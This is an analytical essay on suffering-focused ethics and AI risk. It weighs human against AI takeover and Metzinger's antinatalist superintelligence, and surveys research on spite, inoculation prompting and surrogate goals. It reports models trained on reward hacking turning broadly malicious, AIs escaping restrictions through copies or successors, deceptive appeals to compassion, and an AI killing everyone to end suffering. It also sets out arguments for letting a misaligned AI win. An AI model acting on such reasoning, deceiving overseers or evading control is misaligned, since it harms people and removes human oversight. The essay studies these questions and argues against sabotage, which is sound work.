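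### The dispute over preventing extinction

Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether efforts to prevent human extinction make the long-term future better. They take an optimistic view of ethics, in which the welfare of all beings adds up and new happy lives count as a gain. They also assume that the far future matters. Space colonisation is then the main issue, because almost all future beings would live in futures where it happens.

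They first imagine that humanity spreads through space more or less as it is now, with its farms and wild animals. In their mathematical model, the result is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human counts as much as 28 cows by the first method but only about five by the second, and the ratio shrinks even more for insects. The result therefore depends on how much the suffering of small animals matters, and wild animals are numerous enough to decide it.

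Brauner and Grosse-Holz also make a more general argument about what future people will want. Future people might want what we would want after careful reflection, or things we are neutral about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it very unlikely that they would want exactly what we consider bad, since only a tiny share of all possible preferences are like that. If people with powerful technology mostly pursue good or neutral things, the future should be good on the whole. The argument's weak point is that pursuing such things can have bad side effects. People invented factory farming to get cheap meat, without any wish to hurt chickens.

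The article gives little weight to the idea that future people could decide against colonising space if it looked harmful. Only fairly good people would decide that way, and they would probably have colonised space in a fairly good way. In the worst futures, indifferent or malicious agents are in charge and would colonise space anyway. In one of the article's models, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to stop adds only 0.07.

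Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even pessimists should usually want to prevent extinction. If people died out, a newly evolved intelligent species, aliens or a misaligned AI might colonise space instead. The universe may also already contain suffering that people could relieve, and work against extinction tends to prevent smaller disasters and promote cooperation. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, likewise argues that reducing extinction risk could be good even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same work prevents catastrophes that would leave survivors with a worse future.

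That last argument has little force for AI, since a hostile superintelligence is more likely to kill everyone than to leave a damaged civilisation behind. But the argument about other colonisers applies better to AI than to any other extinction risk. Nuclear war might leave the galaxy empty for millions of years, whereas a misaligned AI that killed everyone would itself be ready to expand. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing extinction by AI is probably good even on the most sceptical view they consider, a strongly suffering-focused one.

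DiGiovanni's long critique of the article includes an ethical argument. If enough mild happiness can outweigh any suffering, then a world of extremely happy people is worse than a world with a vast number of tormented people and an even larger number whose lives are barely worth living. Many people find this unacceptable, and those who do should be less confident that a mostly happy future is a good one.

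DiGiovanni argues that a 1921 prediction that moral progress would reduce the suffering humans cause over the next century would have been badly wrong. He also doubts that people would use their power to help wild animals, since many people who care about nature oppose interfering with it. Even a one in a million chance that people spread wildlife, or simulations of it, to a million planets the size of Earth would add one Earth's worth of wild animal suffering in expectation, while extinction would leave only the wild animals on Earth.

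DiGiovanni then states that preventing extinction reduces expected suffering only if *x* is greater than 1 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the probability that something else colonises space after humans die out and *x* is how many times worse that would be than human colonisation. To favour preventing extinction, a pessimist who thinks *p* is 25% would have to believe that the other colonisers would be more than four times as bad as people.

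For extinction by AI, *p* is much higher. If there is a 90% chance that an AI capable of killing everyone would go on to colonise space, *x* only has to be above about 1.1. On Tomasik's totals, however, *x* is 210 ÷ 228, or about 0.92, which is below that threshold. DiGiovanni finds it plausible, though only very tentatively, that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than people. The dispute therefore depends on a number close to 1 that nobody can estimate precisely, so small changes of opinion about AI or people should change the verdict.

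The two sides also disagree about how much people would do to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough calculation assumes that future people spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would endorse as on goals we would reject. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most anyone should assume, because some efforts to help would involve creating more life and therefore more suffering. Neither figure is based on data. With the lower ratio, human survival would create more suffering than it relieves.

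Brauner defended the article in an online discussion titled *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*. One reader objected to the assumption that sentient tools, such as conscious robots, would on average have neutral lives if their owners did not care about them. People's indifference to chickens has given them cramped cages, disease, and bodies that cause them chronic pain. Brauner replied that the lives of such tools might still be good overall, but accepted that this part of the article was speculative. He said he had never given it much weight, and that the later arguments, about what happens if people die out, were more robust.

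The reader's objection is good, since a designer who wants more work from a conscious tool has no reason to make it happier unless happiness makes it work better. But the objection applies at least as well to a misaligned AI, which would also use tools. It is a reason to think both futures would be worse than Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose, and does little to show which would be worse.

DiGiovanni does not conclude that anyone should try to increase the risk of extinction. Trying to do so would discredit people who want to reduce suffering, betray the trust of people with different values, and make other catastrophes more likely. He thinks people should instead work on making the future better if it happens, which they can do without first settling whether it will be good.

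### A takeover by one person

A human-led future could be controlled by one person or a small group who used advanced AI to seize power. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while present-day AI models are nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than most people. Davidson adds that evolution and everyday life often reward people for behaving badly, whereas developers can choose what to reward an AI for. In the version published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson concedes that future models may be less nice, because companies will train them more to complete profitable tasks and less to be helpful, honest and harmless.

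The person or AI that takes over would not be an average one, though. A person who seizes the world is likely to have dark triad traits, such as psychopathy, and an AI that does so is one its makers failed to align. In a discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, one commenter points out that adjusting for this could matter more for AI, because its values are much harder to predict than a person's.

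Suppose, for example, that people's niceness follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while our guesses about AI have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. If only the least nice 5% would take over, the average human usurper would score about 29 and the average AI usurper about −2. The AI usurper would be much worse even though AI is nicer on average. If the standard deviation for AI were 15, the two usurpers would score about the same.

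A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* reports that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk often discussed the question, and that several who considered it thought a human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter adds that many readers took Davidson to be claiming that a human takeover would be worse, although the wording of the title is only "might be worse".

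Niceness may be the wrong measure for someone who cares mainly about suffering. An AI with no interest in people might score very low and kill everyone without cruelty, while a dictator who kept billions of people alive but enjoyed punishing enemies might score higher. The dictator could cause more suffering than the AI, at least on Earth. But the AI might cause more in the end if it spread through space with workers that could feel pain, unless the dictator's followers did the same.

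## When these views would favour an AI takeover

Human-led and AI-led futures are hard to compare mainly because nobody knows what a misaligned AI would do. With that knowledge, some people who care mainly about suffering might conclude that the AI should win. Their case is strongest if the AI would spread through space without creating anything that can suffer, if its goal is to reduce something, or if it has worked out from our own values that people should stop being born. These possibilities matter to people who judge a takeover purely by its results, but they would not persuade Benatar, or anyone else who thinks people have a right not to be killed, to accept a massacre.

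### An AI that spreads without feeling anything

Suppose an absolute negative utilitarian is sure that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, take over wild animals' habitat, and fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing. The killing would cause some suffering, but there would be none afterwards. Absolute negative utilitarianism would then require this person to let the AI win, and perhaps to help it, just as it requires Smart's ruler to use the weapon.

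On this theory, the AI would be better than the ruler's weapon, which kills only people. An AI that covered the Earth in factories would leave no wild animals to suffer and no room for sentient life to evolve again. It would also occupy planets where life might otherwise begin.

In online debates, critics of the theory object that it gives no weight to the lost human future, including its friendship, discovery and love, instead of weighing these against the suffering.

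Defenders of negative utilitarianism reply that such things do matter, as means of reducing suffering. Friends help people cope with pain, science helps them predict it, and respect for rights spares them from fear. This gives negative utilitarians a good reason to behave decently in ordinary life, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection about extinction, because once nobody is left, there is no suffering for friendship, science or rights to reduce.

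How sure the person must be that the AI won't create suffering minds depends on how much those minds would suffer compared with a human-led future. If the human-led future would contain 100 units of suffering, and we ignore the suffering that the takeover itself causes, letting the AI win is better only if the chance that it creates suffering minds, multiplied by the amount they would suffer, is less than 100 units.

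| Suffering if the AI does create such minds | Confidence needed that it will not |
|---|---|
| 400 | More than 75% |
| 1,000 | More than 90% |
| 10,000 | More than 99% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

Tomasik's made-up totals slightly favour a rogue AI, so someone who trusted them would need no confidence. But a sadistic AI, or one with a sign error in its goals, would belong in the bottom row, and a small chance of either is enough to make a takeover a bad bet.

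The easiest way to become confident that a takeover would leave nothing that can suffer is to believe that only living things can be conscious. Then the details of the AI don't matter, as long as it keeps no people or animals alive. But someone who thinks digital minds are probably possible, as most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey did, would have to know a lot about the AI. Today's systems give little reassurance. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes several independent measures of whether a language model behaves as though its experiences were good or bad. The measures agree more closely in larger models, and the models try to end bad experiences when they can. The paper does not conclude that the models are conscious, but its findings should worry anyone relying on a superintelligence being unable to suffer.

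The person would also have to know what the AI would do for billions of years. Tomasik suggests, for example, that an AI might devote all its resources to physics research in search of a way to satisfy its goal astronomically better than anything else. Most such projects would hurt nobody, but a few might involve vast numbers of painful simulations. Nobody could rely on a rule against creating suffering minds, either. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that an agent can get round restrictions on its own conduct by copying itself elsewhere or building successors that the restrictions don't cover.

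At present, then, nobody could justify the confidence this argument needs. If researchers could guarantee that an AI and all its successors would never create a suffering mind, they would have solved much of the problem of controlling AI. They could then do better, even by negative utilitarian standards, than an AI indifferent to suffering, which would ignore any it found on planets it didn't want.

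### An AI that wants less of something

A maximiser, such as the paperclip AI, can always use another planet to pursue its goal. A minimiser tries to reduce some quantity, and may have nothing left to do once that quantity reaches zero. Tomasik writes that if people lost control of an AI, a minimiser would be "vastly preferable" to a maximiser. On his made-up numbers, a takeover by a minimiser would cause only about a quarter as much suffering as people would, so an absolute negative utilitarian would clearly favour it.

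Much of the worry about maximising AI applies even if humans keep control of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk has listed ways an AI could go badly even when its makers succeed in giving it the goals they intended. One is to give it a goal that can never be fully satisfied, such as classical utilitarianism, and no regard for cooperating with people who hold other values.

In the most familiar story about a minimiser, people ask an AI to end suffering and it kills everyone. The AI could do this without misunderstanding the request, because a medical programme that prevented 999 out of every 1,000 cases of severe pain would still leave some, whereas a world with no nervous systems would have none. Killing everyone would also remove the people who might switch the AI off before it finished. *Extinction Risks from AI* states the general worry as the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued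 to the extreme, will result in human extinction. "To the extreme" matters here, because an AI that made a modest effort to reduce suffering might just design better painkillers.

Most people tell the story of an AI that is asked to end suffering and does so by killing everyone as a warning. An absolute negative utilitarian has to regard the outcome as a success, since the AI did what the theory recommends. The AI is still misaligned, because its users were hoping for painkillers and would reject extinction.

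The argument is sensitive to what exactly the AI is minimising, as a few similar instructions show.

| What the AI minimises | What it might do | Suffering that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Total suffering everywhere | Kill every animal and person, then search other planets for more | Little, apart from any its search causes |
| Reports of suffering | Keep people alive but unable to complain | Nearly all of it, and perhaps more |
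| Average suffering per being | Create vast numbers of beings that suffer slightly | Possibly much more in total |
| Cases of cancer | Kill everything that can get cancer | Whatever its own machines feel |

The third row is the least obvious. Suppose eight billion people suffer ten units each, and an AI that minimises average suffering adds 800 billion simple minds that suffer one unit each. Average suffering falls from 10 units to about 1.1, but total suffering rises from 80 billion units to 880 billion. Such an AI would favour a larger population. Tomasik's preference for minimisers therefore applies only to those that minimise a total.

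Tomasik finds it plausible that a sophisticated AI would have both goals to reduce some things and goals to increase others, since combining pleasure and pain seems to work better than either alone. An AI that wanted less cancer and more knowledge could still spread across the galaxy in pursuit of knowledge.

An AI built to minimise suffering could also have a sign error like the one in SignFlip, so the AI that a negative utilitarian would most want to succeed is one of the most dangerous if it is built with a small mistake.

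Someone relying on this argument would therefore have to know that the AI's main goal was to minimise something, what that thing was, and that neither would change. Present methods cannot verify any of that. The system's answers to direct questions are a poor guide to its goals, and so are its choices in a questionnaire. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a study published on an online forum, inferred each model's preferences from its choices between pairs of outcomes. The study then attached outcomes from the top or bottom third of those preferences to four kinds of writing task, and had three other models judge the results. No model produced reliably better work for the outcomes it supposedly preferred. The models may always try equally hard, so this doesn't prove that they want nothing, but it suggests that a model's stated preferences may reveal little about what it would work towards.

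### Metzinger's benevolent antinatalist

An AI could also come to favour extinction by thinking carefully about what people value. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, sets out such a scenario, in an essay for the online magazine Edge. It has roughly these steps:

1. A superintelligence exists that knows far more than people do and reasons better than they do about everything, including ethics. People accept that this is so.
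2. It is benevolent. It respects our interests and the values we gave it, so there is no alignment problem.
3. It discovers that sentient beings on Earth suffer, and fail to get what they want, much more often than they notice. Evolution has built self-deception into them, and their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance.
4. It accepts that we value happiness, but sees that suffering is more urgent than a mere mirror image of happiness would be. It infers that we have an even higher value, which is to minimise suffering.
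5. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. It concludes that future self-conscious beings on this planet would be better off not existing. People cannot see this because of their "existence bias", and the AI decides to act benevolently.

Metzinger claims only that such an AI is conceivable, meaning that one can describe it without contradiction. He says explicitly that he is not predicting it, and he gives it no probability. He offers the scenario as a tool to keep the debate about AI ethics from becoming shallow, and he distinguishes it from the usual worry about AI with goals hostile to human survival. The antinatalists he has in mind want humanity to end peacefully and would not normally demand that anyone be killed. He has long called for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, and the essay does not argue for building the system.

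The fifth step is hard to deny, but by itself it shows only that never existing spares a person suffering. A being that never exists also can't enjoy anything, so the argument needs the fourth step to explain why the lost enjoyment matters less than the avoided suffering. Metzinger leaves open whether the AI would give suffering absolute priority or only extra weight. If it gave suffering only extra weight, a good enough life would still be worth starting, and the argument would depend entirely on the third step.

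He admits that the third step may be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain might give human lives a positive balance, perhaps with the AI's help. Wild animals would still suffer, and he doubts even a superintelligence could end their suffering.

Existence bias also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that people overrate their lives. Metzinger defines it as a readiness to do almost anything to prolong one's own existence. That would explain why people cling to life, but somebody can cling to life and still think it is going badly. Showing that people overrate their lives requires the separate claim about self-deception, and the evidence for that is the same disputed research on optimism and adaptation that Benatar uses.

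Gloor finds the idea of existence bias plausible and gives priority to reducing suffering, but objects that the scenario leaves out people's life goals and the meaning they find in them. Gloor's main criticism is that the AI's makers would have to decide what "doing ethics" means before it could start. If the AI inferred our values from our actual choices, it would never conclude that we were biased, because it would treat our wish to go on living as another thing we value. If it instead worked out what we would want with better information and more consistent values, it might reach antinatalism. But there are many ways to make a person's values consistent, and somebody would have to choose one.

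Metzinger's view of ethics strengthens this criticism. He denies that there are moral facts for the AI to discover, and says that the AI only looks for the best way to make our intuitions consistent. If nearly everyone rejects the result after hearing the arguments, that is evidence that the AI has misunderstood us. It isn't conclusive, since most people in the past were wrong about slavery by today's standards. Gloor leaves readers to choose between letting an AI overrule the wish to continue existing and ruling this out from the start.

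Whether an AI would question its goals at all depends on how its makers built it. Tomasik suggests that an AI designed to protect its goals from any change would treat philosophy much as we treat the digits of pi, as something to observe that doesn't affect what we want. An AI with a messier, more human-like design might be more inclined to ask what its goals were for.

Metzinger's scenario need not involve a takeover, even if the AI were right. He thinks people would immediately declare war on it. If the AI backed down, humanity would continue. If it honestly persuaded everyone, people would stop having children, and most pro-extinctionists would approve. A takeover would begin only if the AI overrode people's refusal, for example by secretly making everyone infertile. Benatar rejects such coercion, so only antinatalists who accept it would have reason to welcome a takeover.

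Those antinatalists would have to know beforehand that the AI's argument was sound and its benevolence real. People could partly check the argument by studying how good lives are without relying on what the AI told them. Checking its benevolence would be much harder, because a deceptive AI that wanted people out of the way could make the same appeal to compassion and dismiss every objection as existence bias. Anyone who helped an AI take power because it promised a painless end to human suffering would be trusting it about the thing it had most reason to lie about.

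### What language models answer

Today's language models are far from Metzinger's superintelligence, but researchers have tested how some of them weigh pain against other things. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models played a game for points in which some choices came with a stated amount of pain or pleasure. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) gives the wording for a follow-up test. The model's goal is to maximise points. It picks a number from 1 to 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a "momentary feeling of pain". The prompts rate the pain from 1 to 10, or describe it in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

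In the 2024 experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each showed at least one trade-off, in which most responses stopped pursuing points once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild, and tended to prefer points to pleasure however intense the pleasure. According to the summary in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), most of the models avoided pain more than they sought pleasure.

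Given the follow-up's wording, that may be only weak evidence of negative utilitarianism, though it looks a little like it. Choosing 2 instead of 3 loses only one point in a game with no prize, so refusing even mild pain is hardly an extreme choice. The pain was also supposed to be the model's own, so we can infer little about whether it would sacrifice other people's happiness to prevent other people's suffering, and the models are two years old.

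*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) addressed the moral question more directly by measuring models' agreement with two parts of utilitarian thinking, impartial concern for everyone's welfare and willingness to harm some people for the greater good. Most models strongly endorsed the first and strongly rejected the second, which matched neither the general public nor any particular moral theory, though larger models were closer to the public. Someone who wants an AI to kill everyone to reduce suffering needs it to accept harm as a means, which most of these models rejected.

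Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost all the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. The models were estimating probability, so their answers don't show whether any of them would welcome the outcome.

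## What suffering-focused writers want done about AI

The best-known suffering-focused writers on AI mostly propose making AI easier to correct or stopping people from building some systems at all. They do not recommend letting a misaligned AI take over. They differ from most people in AI safety about which disasters to prevent first and how much to plan for prevention failing.

### Worst cases before utopias

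Gloor set out the main line of reasoning in 2018. Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Negative utilitarianism is the obvious example, but a classical utilitarian who expected the future to be terrible would also qualify. Gloor very roughly places the dividing line at views that require 100 units of extreme happiness to outweigh one unit of extreme suffering.

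Gloor then imagines two futures, each with a 10% chance. In one, life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it does today, with its poverty, illness and factory farms. In the other, a civilisation spreads through space and fills it with miserable beings. If the Earth-bound future contains one unit of suffering and the space future a million, turning the first into a paradise would remove 0.1 units of expected suffering, while making the second one percentage point less likely would remove 10,000. Gloor concludes that people who care mainly about suffering should work on preventing the worst futures and leave the work of creating utopias to others.

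The same reasoning makes Gloor lukewarm about preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Gloor thinks survivors would probably rebuild, and puts the chance that such a catastrophe would only delay space colonisation at 80 to 90%. Gloor infers that preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation 10 to 20% more likely. That overstates the effect, because prevention makes no difference if no catastrophe would have happened. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, preventing it makes colonisation only one or two percentage points more likely. Prevention also keeps the world more stable, which Gloor counts in its favour.

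Gloor treats AI differently from other extinction risks because a misaligned superintelligence would itself advance technology and probably colonise space, so preventing a takeover often also prevents s-risks. Tomasik likewise favours safety work on highly capable AI over efforts to reduce extinction risks that would not lead to space colonisation.

Predicting the effects of one's work over millions of years may be impossible, but DiGiovanni argues that it is unnecessary, because some states of the world last for a very long time once entered, and a superintelligence that protects its own goals could create one. People then need to predict only which near-term choices lead to such a state and which states are worse. This is easier but still hard, since people disagree about whether human control or AI control would cause more suffering.

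DiGiovanni also says that aligning AI with what people intend is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks, because people might intend something cruel and a misaligned AI might create nothing that suffers. Gloor expects ordinary alignment work to be neutral or slightly positive from a suffering-focused view, and strongly positive if researchers take special care to avoid the worst failures. Gloor is more enthusiastic about policies that prevent an AI arms race.

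Since then the Center on Long-Term Risk has turned to the behaviour of actual AI systems. In its *2025 Plans*, it planned for most of its research that year to be work with language models, and wrote that many promising measures against s-risks depend on AI companies, safety researchers and government AI safety institutes. The two main agendas in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* are learning how language models acquire malicious characters and making bargaining between AIs less dangerous.

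### Making failures harmless

Most AI safety research tries to prevent failure. Suffering-focused researchers also want to choose how a system fails, and their proposals include the following:

- Keep the AI correctable, so that people can notice miserable minds and intervene.
- Give early systems modest jobs. Gloor suggests an AI that would prevent arms races and stabilise the world, without trying to represent human values in full, while people took their time over what to do next.
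- Supply a backup goal. If the AI's main goal proved unusable, it would switch to something harmless, such as solving a fixed list of mathematical problems and then stopping.
- Keep the AI's goal far from any goal that would reward suffering.

The last proposal addresses near misses such as SignFlip, in which an error reverses the AI's goal. If an AI's only task is to make a certain medicine, the reversed version would at worst destroy that medicine. Gloor notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety researcher who is not suffering-focused, has made the same point about early systems.

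However, an AI that knows nothing about human values has no reason to avoid causing suffering by accident. For example, a powerful AI that develops medicines might run simulations of patients who feel pain. The proposal therefore works best for systems that are too weak to run such simulations or that people can still switch off. Researchers also can't yet read an AI's goal directly and measure how far it is from a disastrous one, so they have mostly tested narrower ideas about malice and threats.

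### Less spiteful AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. It includes vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups. The Center describes four ways in which training might produce it:

- Spite can work as a threat, because opponents give way to an agent that will fight at any cost.
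- Harming others can be a direct route to success when agents compete.
- An AI can copy it from people, who often retaliate even when they gain nothing by it.
- An AI can overgeneralise from something milder, as people do when they take revenge out of all proportion to the offence.

Competition between agents can reward spite. Suppose two agents would score 10 and 12, and developers keep only the higher scorer. If the weaker agent can give up 2 points to lower its rival's score by 5, it wins by 8 to 7, though both have done worse. If developers instead kept every agent that scored at least 9, the spiteful agent would fail. The Center therefore suggests selecting agents on their own performance, using fewer games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and filtering vengeful examples out of the training data.

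Developers may still want an AI to punish others sometimes, for example to deter cheating, so researchers need a way to tell reasonable punishment from spite. An AI known to be mild might also get worse deals from aggressive rivals, though the Center expects this effect to be small. A deeper difficulty is that these measures matter most when developers have failed to control what an AI wants, yet they require developers to control one part of it. That is possible only if habits from early training predictably shape the AI's final goals. The Center is not confident that they do, but thinks some of the measures take little enough effort to be worth pursuing.

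The published experiments concern malice more broadly. In one experiment listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, a team trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing a poem to score well under a flawed marking scheme. After this training, GPT-4.1 fantasised about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

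The Center's researchers also led work on inoculation prompting, a method for preventing unwanted traits. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove it afterwards. In a toy example, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English after the instruction was removed. The researchers think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The method also reduced the broad misalignment that follows from narrow training.

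In later work the team found that prompts resembling the training instruction could still bring out the bad trait, and that the method could also weaken the wanted one. Mixing in some clearly safe examples under ordinary prompts largely removed the first problem. Another team replaced the instruction with a removable add-on to the model and tested it in nine set-ups across five families of models. The add-on often kept more of the wanted trait than an instruction did, but usually suppressed the bad one less. These results are useful to any AI company, and Anthropic has found that inoculation prompting helps against cheating. But they concern how chatbots answer, and a superintelligence that chose its own goals might not keep the character its makers gave it.

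The Center has also studied whether training on games with strict winners and losers makes models spiteful. It had not published the results by the time of its 2025 review.

### Threats that hurt nobody

If an AI cares about preventing suffering, its enemies can threaten to cause suffering to get what they want from it. A surrogate goal is meant to deflect such threats. The AI's makers give it an extra goal that nobody else cares about, such as preventing money from being burned, and make it care about that as much as about the thing they want to protect. An enemy that would have threatened to create a billion suffering minds can then threaten to burn money instead. The AI is as likely to give in as before, so the enemy loses nothing, but nobody suffers if the enemy carries out the threat.

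*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) was the first attempt to build surrogate goals into language models. The researchers used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model passes if it is as likely to give in to the second threat as it originally was to the first.

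The team compared several methods. The simplest explained surrogate goals in the prompt and asked the model to adopt one. Another trained the model on examples. A third used three separate conversations, in which the model judged whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated any such threat into the ordinary threat it stood for, and responded to the translation. Separating the steps matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless might refuse to give in to it, which would defeat the purpose.

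Training matched the intended behaviour best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The team also ran 1,216 scenarios in which somebody might burn money for other reasons, to check whether the models had become too concerned with saving banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points and training changed them by about 9, so the team favoured the three-step method overall. Those side effects would matter more if developers also wanted a surrogate goal to guard against sign errors. If an AI hated burnt money more than anything else, a sign error would lead it to burn money instead of tormenting people, but without the error it would put protecting money above everything else.

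The experiments are early and limited. Oesterheld and colleagues used models as old as GPT-3.5, which refused to answer so often that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could only give in to a threat or reject it. The experiments tested how the target of a threat responds, but not whether the threatener would switch to the harmless threat. If both threats work equally well, the threatener has no reason to switch, so DiGiovanni describes making the AI care slightly more about the surrogate.

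DiGiovanni also discusses cases where bargaining breaks down. Suppose one AI demands half of some resource, and another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree in advance that, if talks failed, they would accept the result of a simulated war, or at least fight without the device. But each side might then demand more, because failure would do less harm. Each AI would need to convince the other that it was demanding no more than it would have without the agreement.

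This research can conflict with ordinary safety advice. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that if a war between AIs had already killed everyone, this rule would stop the surviving AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is left to consult, and thinks it would add very little risk. But a deceptive AI could exploit any rule that loosened once the AI could not reach its overseers.

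### Not building systems that might suffer

In 2021 Metzinger proposed a global moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. During the ban, researchers would work out which systems could suffer, and their findings could justify ending it early, refining it or extending it. The proposal does not depend on antinatalism, since someone who is glad to have been born can still think it reckless to create a kind of mind whose experiences nobody understands and then copy it by the million.

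The scope of the moratorium depends on what "knowingly" means. A company that trains a language model for office work is not trying to create consciousness, and it can truthfully say that nobody knows whether the model is conscious. If that is enough to exempt the company, the moratorium would stop only a few specialised laboratories. If serious uncertainty counts as a risk, the ban might cover most advanced AI, since most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey think digital minds are possible. Only the broad reading would prevent suffering on a large scale, but companies would fight it harder.

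The philosopher Sander Beckers reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by combining two worries. Some people think even a small chance that AI will cause extreme human suffering deserves serious attention, and others say the same about a small chance that people will cause extreme suffering to AI. Beckers finds the assumptions behind both worries questionable, but argues that anyone who accepts them has a moral obligation to campaign for a ban on developing conscious AI. People who already have these worries can see from the argument what follows from them, but they can avoid the conclusion by dropping the assumptions. Those who reason from very small chances of very bad outcomes also have to explain why they apply this reasoning only to AI, when any pregnancy carries a small chance of a life of agony.

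Stricter control of AI may itself be a form of mistreatment. Some philosophers argue that if an AI has interests of its own, aligning it could involve deceiving it, making it suffer or wrongfully destroying it. Mainstream safety researchers rely on tests in which they mislead a model about its situation, and they retrain models that misbehave. This harms nobody if the models cannot feel anything, but if they can, not building them is the only way to avoid choosing between human safety and the welfare of AI.

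A moratorium on conscious AI would not stop anyone from building an unconscious superintelligence, which could still kill everyone and later create workers that suffer. Gloor hopes that an AI aligned with some concern for suffering would run fewer and less detailed simulations, and accept slightly less efficient robots if they suffered less. Gloor thinks this is important even at a 5% credence that digital minds can be sentient, because there could be so many of them.

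### Good control, bad values

Jonathan Leighton, who directs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, and David Veldran published *The moral blind spot in AI governance* in July 2026. They argue that people who govern AI have largely overlooked intense suffering, mainly because societies do not prioritize preventing it. They sort the risks into three categories.

| Category | Some of the scenarios listed |
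|---|---|
| People misuse AI | Governments use it for surveillance and repression; companies use it to optimise factory farming |
| A misaligned AI escapes control | It exploits people as resources, retaliates against them, or eliminates sentient life out of "benevolence" |
| An AI aligned with flawed values escapes control | It locks in present practices, expands factory farming and wild animal suffering, or replicates lives full of severe, chronic suffering |

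Mainstream safety researchers already study the first two categories, though mostly for reasons other than suffering. The third is unusual because the harm would come from values the engineers had succeeded in giving the AI. An AI that locked in the values of 1750 might have kept slavery going for centuries, and one that locked in today's values might do the same for battery cages.

Leighton and Veldran list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life as a danger, so they evidently want more than the smallest possible amount of suffering. They ask policymakers and developers to:

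1. make the prevention of suffering a priority in governing and developing AI;
2. assess how AI systems affect suffering;
3. ensure responsible human control over AI systems;
4. pursue international cooperation based on compassionate values.

The third demand, to keep people in control, is in tension with the third category of risk. If people's values are the problem, the people in control will act on those same values. The demand makes sense only if people remain able to change course, which is a reason not to let any government or company use AI to make its own values permanent.

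The second demand would add the most to existing practice. A developer might have to find out, for example, whether software that cuts costs on poultry farms does so by crowding the birds. Stewart reports in *The Animal Gap in AI Governance* that an analysis of intergovernmental AI frameworks found they systematically leave out animals' interests. The frameworks rarely mention animals, and then usually as a resource or as part of an ecosystem.

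The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* would apply the same test to mainstream proposals. Governments usually justify monitoring AI systems or restricting their use by pointing to national security, bioweapons or economic stability. The Center wants researchers to examine whether these measures also reduce suffering and to change them where they don't. It also wants them to choose priorities by the size of a problem, how solvable it is and how few people work on it. Many of the resulting policies would match mainstream ones, but the differences could matter where the possible victims are animals or digital minds, who cannot vote or complain.

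### Reasons not to act against human survival

Some of these writers' moral views imply that an empty world would be better than a likely human future. One reader objected to Gloor that an absolute negative utilitarian "should, perhaps, really be trying to blow up the world", and so has little in common with milder downside-focused people. Gloor replied that the two groups' practical priorities for the long-term future largely coincide, and that nobody should sabotage other people's efforts.

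Part of the reason is that people with different values gain from cooperating. Gloor imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, and the other becomes pessimistic after reading some new arguments. If the pessimist started sabotaging the optimist's work, the optimist would have as good a reason to sabotage the pessimist's, and both would achieve less. Cooperation also gives suffering-focused people influence. If working openly with AI developers had a 5% chance of halving the 100 units of suffering in a future, it would prevent 2.5 units on average. A plot to wipe out humanity with a one in a million chance of preventing all 100 units would prevent 0.0001 units on average, and it would end the cooperation.

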